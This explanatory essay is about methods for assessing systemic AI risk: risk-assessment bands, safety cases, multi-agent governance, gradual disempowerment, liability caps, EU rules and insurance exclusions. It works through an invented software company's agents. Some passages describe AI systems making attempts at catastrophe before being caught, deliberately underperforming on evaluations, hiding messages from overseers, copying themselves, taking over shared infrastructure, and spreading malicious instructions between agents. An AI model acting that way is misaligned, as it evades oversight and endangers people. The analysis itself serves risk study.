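The framework places the 2% chance in the second highest of its nine likelihood levels, which covers chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The lowest of its six severity levels starts at one death or $10 million of damage, the second at 20 deaths or $200 million, and the highest at 500 million deaths. If the leak cost each of the 200 customers $100,000, the total would be $20 million, which is in the lowest level. At $10,000 each, the total would be $2 million, which is below the scale but could bankrupt the company. A small firm would need to add lower levels of its own.

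It should also check the published table before using it. Putting 12 million people out of work for a year counts as level 4, but level 5 starts at 15,000, which is presumably a misprint.

The bands are very wide. A chance of 1% to 10% and a loss of $10 million to $200 million give an expected loss between $0.1 million and $20 million. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer wide bands to false precision, and that seems right for harms that nobody has seen yet. But a range this wide won't help the company choose between two safeguards if one is only twice as good as the other.

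### How harm changes along the way

A propagation operator is a named mechanism by which harm accumulates, transforms or spreads between the steps of a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 of them, including these:

| Operator | Meaning | A possible case in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up to a major one | Wrong answers slowly drive customers away |
| Correlation | Many users or copies do the same thing, which a test of one would not reveal | Customers' own agents all follow the same bad advice |
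| Accrual | An event that is unlikely soon becomes likely over time | A 1% chance each month becomes 45% over five years |
| Compounding | Harm appears only in combination with another problem or an unusual case | A leaked message happens to contain a password |
| Entrainment | Using the system creates pressure to keep using it | The company cuts its ticket checkers and can't easily rehire them |

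Their "compounding" is not the self-feeding growth that the word has meant so far.

Assessors apply operators to an existing pathway to produce new ones. Suppose the leaked records contain the password of a customer who runs an app with 5,000 business users. If the attacker gets into the app and each user loses $50,000, the damage is $250 million and moves up to the second severity level. If one leak in ten leads to this, its chance over the year is 0.2%. The expected loss is then $0.5 million, compared with $0.4 million for the original pathway, so leaving out the rarer pathway would miss more than half of the total expected loss.

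The operator prompts assessors to consider the second problem, but they still have to estimate its size (the "one in ten") themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors usually rely on structured expert judgement for the steps that pass through society, because good data are rarely available.

### Recording uncertainty

For each pathway, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. In the log entry for the leak, they might note that the 0.25 came from a short test with one model. If the agent followed such instructions every time, the chance of the whole pathway would rise to 8%, which is still in the same band. It would pass 10% and move up a band if the yearly chance of an attempt were also above 62.5%. The company therefore has reason both to test the agent again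 and to find out how often attackers try.

When team members' risk estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons and estimate again. The team then uses the highest estimate that any member still holds after this discussion. This makes the team less likely to understate a risk, but even the highest estimate can be too low.

The framework's summary can also hide combined risk, because it reports the highest risk level among the pathways in each group. A group with one pathway that has a 2% chance of happening within the year would get the same headline level as a group with 50 such pathways, if all were equally severe. If the 50 were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 64%. A separate table counts the pathways at each level, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

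None of this proves an upper limit on harm. Even if every estimate were a true upper limit, their sum would limit only the risk from the pathways on the list. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately aim for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety or fully deal with risks nobody has thought of. In their comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high on seven of nine criteria but low on enforcing objectivity.

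### Safety cases for a whole deployment

In a safety case, the developer argues that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and an evaluator decides whether the argument holds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies this to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer might have to show that the chance of such a catastrophe during the deployment is below 0.1%.

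Their argument covers what they call the macrosystem, which includes the AI models, other software, and the people needed to run it safely. Their six steps could also be used for smaller harms, such as a bad release by the invented company:

| Step | In the invented company |
|---|---|
| Define the whole deployment and the decision | Both agents, the queue, the engineer and the build server; whether to keep publishing |
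| List unacceptable outcomes | A harmful version reaches customers |
| Justify assumptions about the setting | Customers report a broken version within a day |
| Divide the deployment into subsystems | The support agent with its filter; the coding agent with the engineer |
| Assess each subsystem alone | The support agent can write only to the ticket queue |
| Assess subsystems together | A ticket leads the coding agent to propose a harmful change |

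The support agent passes the fifth step because it cannot change the library on its own. The harmful ticket appears only in the sixth step.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that individual subsystems are safe. The developer can argue that a system is incapable of causing the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, that the system behaves reliably although it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments in this order as AI becomes more capable.

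The chance that at least one of many subsystems causes a catastrophe might seem easy to calculate. With n independent subsystems that each have a chance p, it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 subsystems at 0.1% each, this gives 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this as too simple, partly because a developer who catches one attempt can shut everything down before the next. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is:

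P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 90% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If a system starts making attempts and continues until one succeeds or is caught, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that staff recognise an attempt and act on it at once. At OpenAI, staff saw several warning signs before agents attacked Hugging Face, but the tests continued. A system may also learn from attempts that nobody notices, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

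Interactions between AI systems are much harder to assess. Clymer and colleagues point out that it would be difficult to train a thousand systems to cooperate in taking over a mock company to see whether they could. They suggest looking for strategies that work better in groups, such as many systems attacking at once so that nobody has time to respond. Developers could then measure how a group's output improves as it grows from 10 systems to 100 and 1,000, although the systems might deliberately underperform.

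If the risk is a malicious instruction spreading between systems, the developer could argue that attackers can't refine the instruction by trial and error, that the systems have different weaknesses, that monitoring would stop the spread, or that staff could quarantine affected systems in time. Evidence that different models often make the same mistakes weakens the second argument.

### Where the assessor draws the edge

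Wisakanto and colleagues object that assessors can end up defining a setting narrower than the one where the AI will operate, because they need to keep the argument manageable. They add that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

The invented company could easily make this mistake by drawing the boundary around the support agent and the ticket queue. It could then truthfully report that the agent never changes code, but its safety case would leave out everything that makes the agent dangerous. Drawing the boundary around the company's own systems is better, but the company could still assume, without saying so in the safety case, that customers won't pass the library on.

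The method offers some protection against this. The whole deployment must include the people and software that keep it safe, and the third step requires reasons for any assumption about the outside world. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that evaluators hear a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. These measures will help most if the writers of the risk case can question where the developer set the boundary of the deployment.

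The company could also compare the edge with its permission map, to check that every arrow crossing the edge has a matching assumption in the third step. For the arrow from the build server to the 200 customers, the company would have to write down what it assumes customers do with a new version, and somebody could check this by asking them.

Even a risk assessment with a broad scope may leave out some indirect effects. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by a deployment only if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the deployment's AI systems. If an agent's misleading summary persuades a manager to do something disastrous, assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as direct involvement.

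### Agents that meet outside the company

Reid and colleagues focus on what happens when agents cross the edge. In their August 2026 framework, the amount of governance that the agents share determines what can go wrong and who can do anything about it. The last column below applies this to the invented company:

| Setting | Source of new failures | Who holds the controls | What the company can't see |
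|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Interactions between its own agents | That organisation | Links that nobody recorded, such as the ticket queue |
| Several organisations share rules | Conflicting incentives | The members together | Other members' instructions to their agents |
| Open environment | Behaviour of large populations of agents | Mostly public infrastructure and collective action | Who runs an agent, and how many others it deals with |

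Some of the failures that Reid and colleagues discuss weaken oversight. Agents might hide messages in ordinary text, develop ways of communicating that people can't follow, or produce more requests than reviewers can handle. Other failures come from the group itself, as when agents copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure, or together gain abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved.

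Within its own systems, the company can require approval before an agent acts. In a marketplace shared with other firms, it needs those firms to agree to rules and follow them. For open environments, Reid and colleagues consider locking down what an agent may do and letting general-purpose agents take part in governance that no single body controls. The company could lock down its own agent by itself, but this would not restrict the other agents that its agent meets.

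Several of the necessary controls don't fully exist yet. Reid and colleagues identify gaps in methods for testing groups of agents and in standards for establishing an agent's identity. They also warn that some ways of overseeing agents depend on features of current models that may not last.

The framework should help a company recognise where its control ends, but it isn't a complete list of risks. Reid and colleagues selected the failures with the most relevant evidence. They focus on interactions between agents and leave out cases where a responsible person breaks agreed rules, so the framework mostly doesn't cover an engineer who approves a bad change at the end of a long day.

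### Acceptable decisions that add up

All these methods assess one deployment or a group of interacting agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that great harm could also come from many organisations making decisions that each look acceptable, even if no AI system seized power or malfunctioned.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people at all. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because companies and states need their work. The paper points out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. Companies need capable workers and customers with money to spend, so they usually have some reason to care about both.

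If AI replaces most human work, employers and governments will depend less on people. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that can operate without the strikers. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one that taxes their wages.

Each company could have a good reason to contribute to this. The invented company cuts its ticket checkers from ten to four because its AI agent is cheaper, and a rival that keeps all ten may have to charge more. Kulveit and colleagues expect such pressure to extend from routine work to investment and purchasing decisions. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them even easier to replace.

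The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people stay comfortable through investments or government payments but lose influence over the economy's direction. In an absolute loss, which is more extreme, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though measured economic output is high. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of this kind an existential catastrophe.

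A risk assessment at any one company would miss the combined effect of job losses across companies. Six fewer jobs at one company have no measurable effect on the bargaining power of workers in general, so every company could truthfully report a negligible contribution.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may break the historical pattern, in which people worried about machines for centuries but technology generally left them better off. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. AI, they argue, could eventually do nearly all mental work, including whatever people might have moved on to. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it depends on AI becoming that capable and cheap. In software development, for example, human work at the later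 stages still seems to limit releases.

People might also notice the problem and stop it, for example by voting to tax AI companies or to reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems people would use to resist are also under pressure. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them grow further. Resistance could therefore be difficult, but it might still succeed. States have restricted profitable industries before, and a visible fall in wages could make voters more determined.

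A third possibility is that reliable AI would protect people's influence. If everyone had an assistant that served their interests, it could warn them about harmful policies and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough, because a perfectly obedient system will still help a company replace its staff. Both points can be true, and the outcome may depend on whether ordinary people have assistants as capable as those of companies and governments.

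*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI development needs chips, electricity, investors and working governments. If the loss of human influence damaged these, it might slow the AI progress causing that loss. But a slowdown wouldn't necessarily restore people's influence, and in the milder version the economy keeps growing, so nothing would interrupt progress.

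The argument describes a plausible mechanism, but its six central claims don't include a rate at which influence would disappear, so it doesn't support a bound or even a numerical estimate. It does suggest economy-wide measures, such as workers' share of income, that no single company would track in its own assessment.

### Contracts limit who pays

Lawyers can set much more exact limits, but on liability. A contract can cap what one company owes another at a precise sum without preventing any of the harm.

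AI suppliers' business terms commonly exclude liability for some kinds of loss, such as consequential loss and lost profits, and cap liability for everything else at the fees the customer recently paid. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2025), for example, excluded both and capped other liability at the previous 12 months' fees, with some exceptions.

Suppose the invented company pays its model supplier $120,000 a year, and each of its 200 customers pays the company $20,000. Both sets of contracts cap liability at a year's fees. A harmful release then costs each customer $50,000, or $10 million in total. If the company is liable to its customers and the supplier is liable to the company, the most each will bear is:

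| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers | $6,000,000 |
| The company | $3,880,000 |
| The model supplier | $120,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 |

The company owes its customers 200 × $20,000 = $4 million and recovers $120,000 from the supplier. If the customers' losses were all lost profits, and their contracts excluded those, the customers would bear the full $10 million, which is the total harm in every case.

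English courts have traditionally read "consequential loss" in a contract narrowly, as loss that arises from special circumstances the parties knew about, so the term doesn't mean the same as an indirect effect. Harm that passed through three other companies might count as direct, while an unusual loss to the first customer might count as consequential.

The caps have legal limits. In the UK, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A cap also generally binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer has passed the library on to its own users, those users may be able to sue the company for more than the cap, although they would need a legal basis other than the contract.

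### What EU rules cover

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) recognises that harm can spread through a chain of organisations. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to areas such as public health, safety or society as a whole. The definition also requires that the risk can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

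The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties may make harm less likely, but the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't limit how much harm a model may cause.

It also covers less than the everyday meaning of "systemic". A harmful ticket could affect all 200 of the invented company's customers through an unprotected queue and automatic installation, even if the agents ran on small models. Gradual disempowerment also fits awkwardly, because it would affect society as a whole but would come from thousands of companies' decisions rather than from any one model.

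The EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum does not depend on how much damage a violation contributed to. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, even if its violation contributed to €100 billion of damage.

The EU's rules for financial firms address the chain of providers more directly. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022), which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must specify whether the provider may use subcontractors and on what conditions. The firm remains responsible for meeting its own legal duties, however long the chain is.

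More detailed rules followed in 2025. Before allowing subcontracting, a bank must consider whether its provider can identify and oversee the subcontractors. The provider must tell the bank about important changes, and the bank can end the contract if the provider makes them despite the bank's objection. If the invented company provided such a service to a bank, its model supplier could be one of the subcontractors, and the company might need the bank's agreement before moving its agents to another supplier.

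The EU's financial supervisors drafted an article requiring banks to monitor the chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected it in January 2025 as going beyond the powers in the Act, and the final rules omit it. The rules also deal mainly with a bank's suppliers. They can help the bank find out whose model it depends on, but not who would be harmed if customers acted on bad advice from its own agent.

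### What insurers exclude

A company's insurance may not cover the losses its contracts leave it to bear, because insurers have begun writing exclusions for AI. General business policies were mostly written before agents were common and often didn't mention AI, so insurers could end up covering AI losses without having charged for them. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI, while a narrower one keeps cover for injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

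The *Financial Times* reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (November 2025) that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them offer such exclusions. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers depend on most customers not claiming in the same year, so a failure that many companies share is a particular problem for them.

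These exclusions are optional, and some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures, so a company has to read its own policy to find out whether it is covered. A separate policy will have a maximum payout, and the company or its customers bear any loss above that amount.

An exclusion could also seriously harm the invented company's customers. Suppose the company's policy excludes the harmful release, and the company has only $2 million to meet the $4 million it owes. With $120,000 from its supplier, it can pay $2.12 million before it goes bankrupt. The customers then bear $7.88 million of the $10 million loss, although their contracts entitled them to recover more.

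Contracts and insurance can still reduce harm if they require the company to change what it does. A customer could insist that the company release each version to ten customers before the other 190, or an insurer could make this a condition of cover. The staged release itself would then limit the harm, and the contract would give the company a reason to keep using it.
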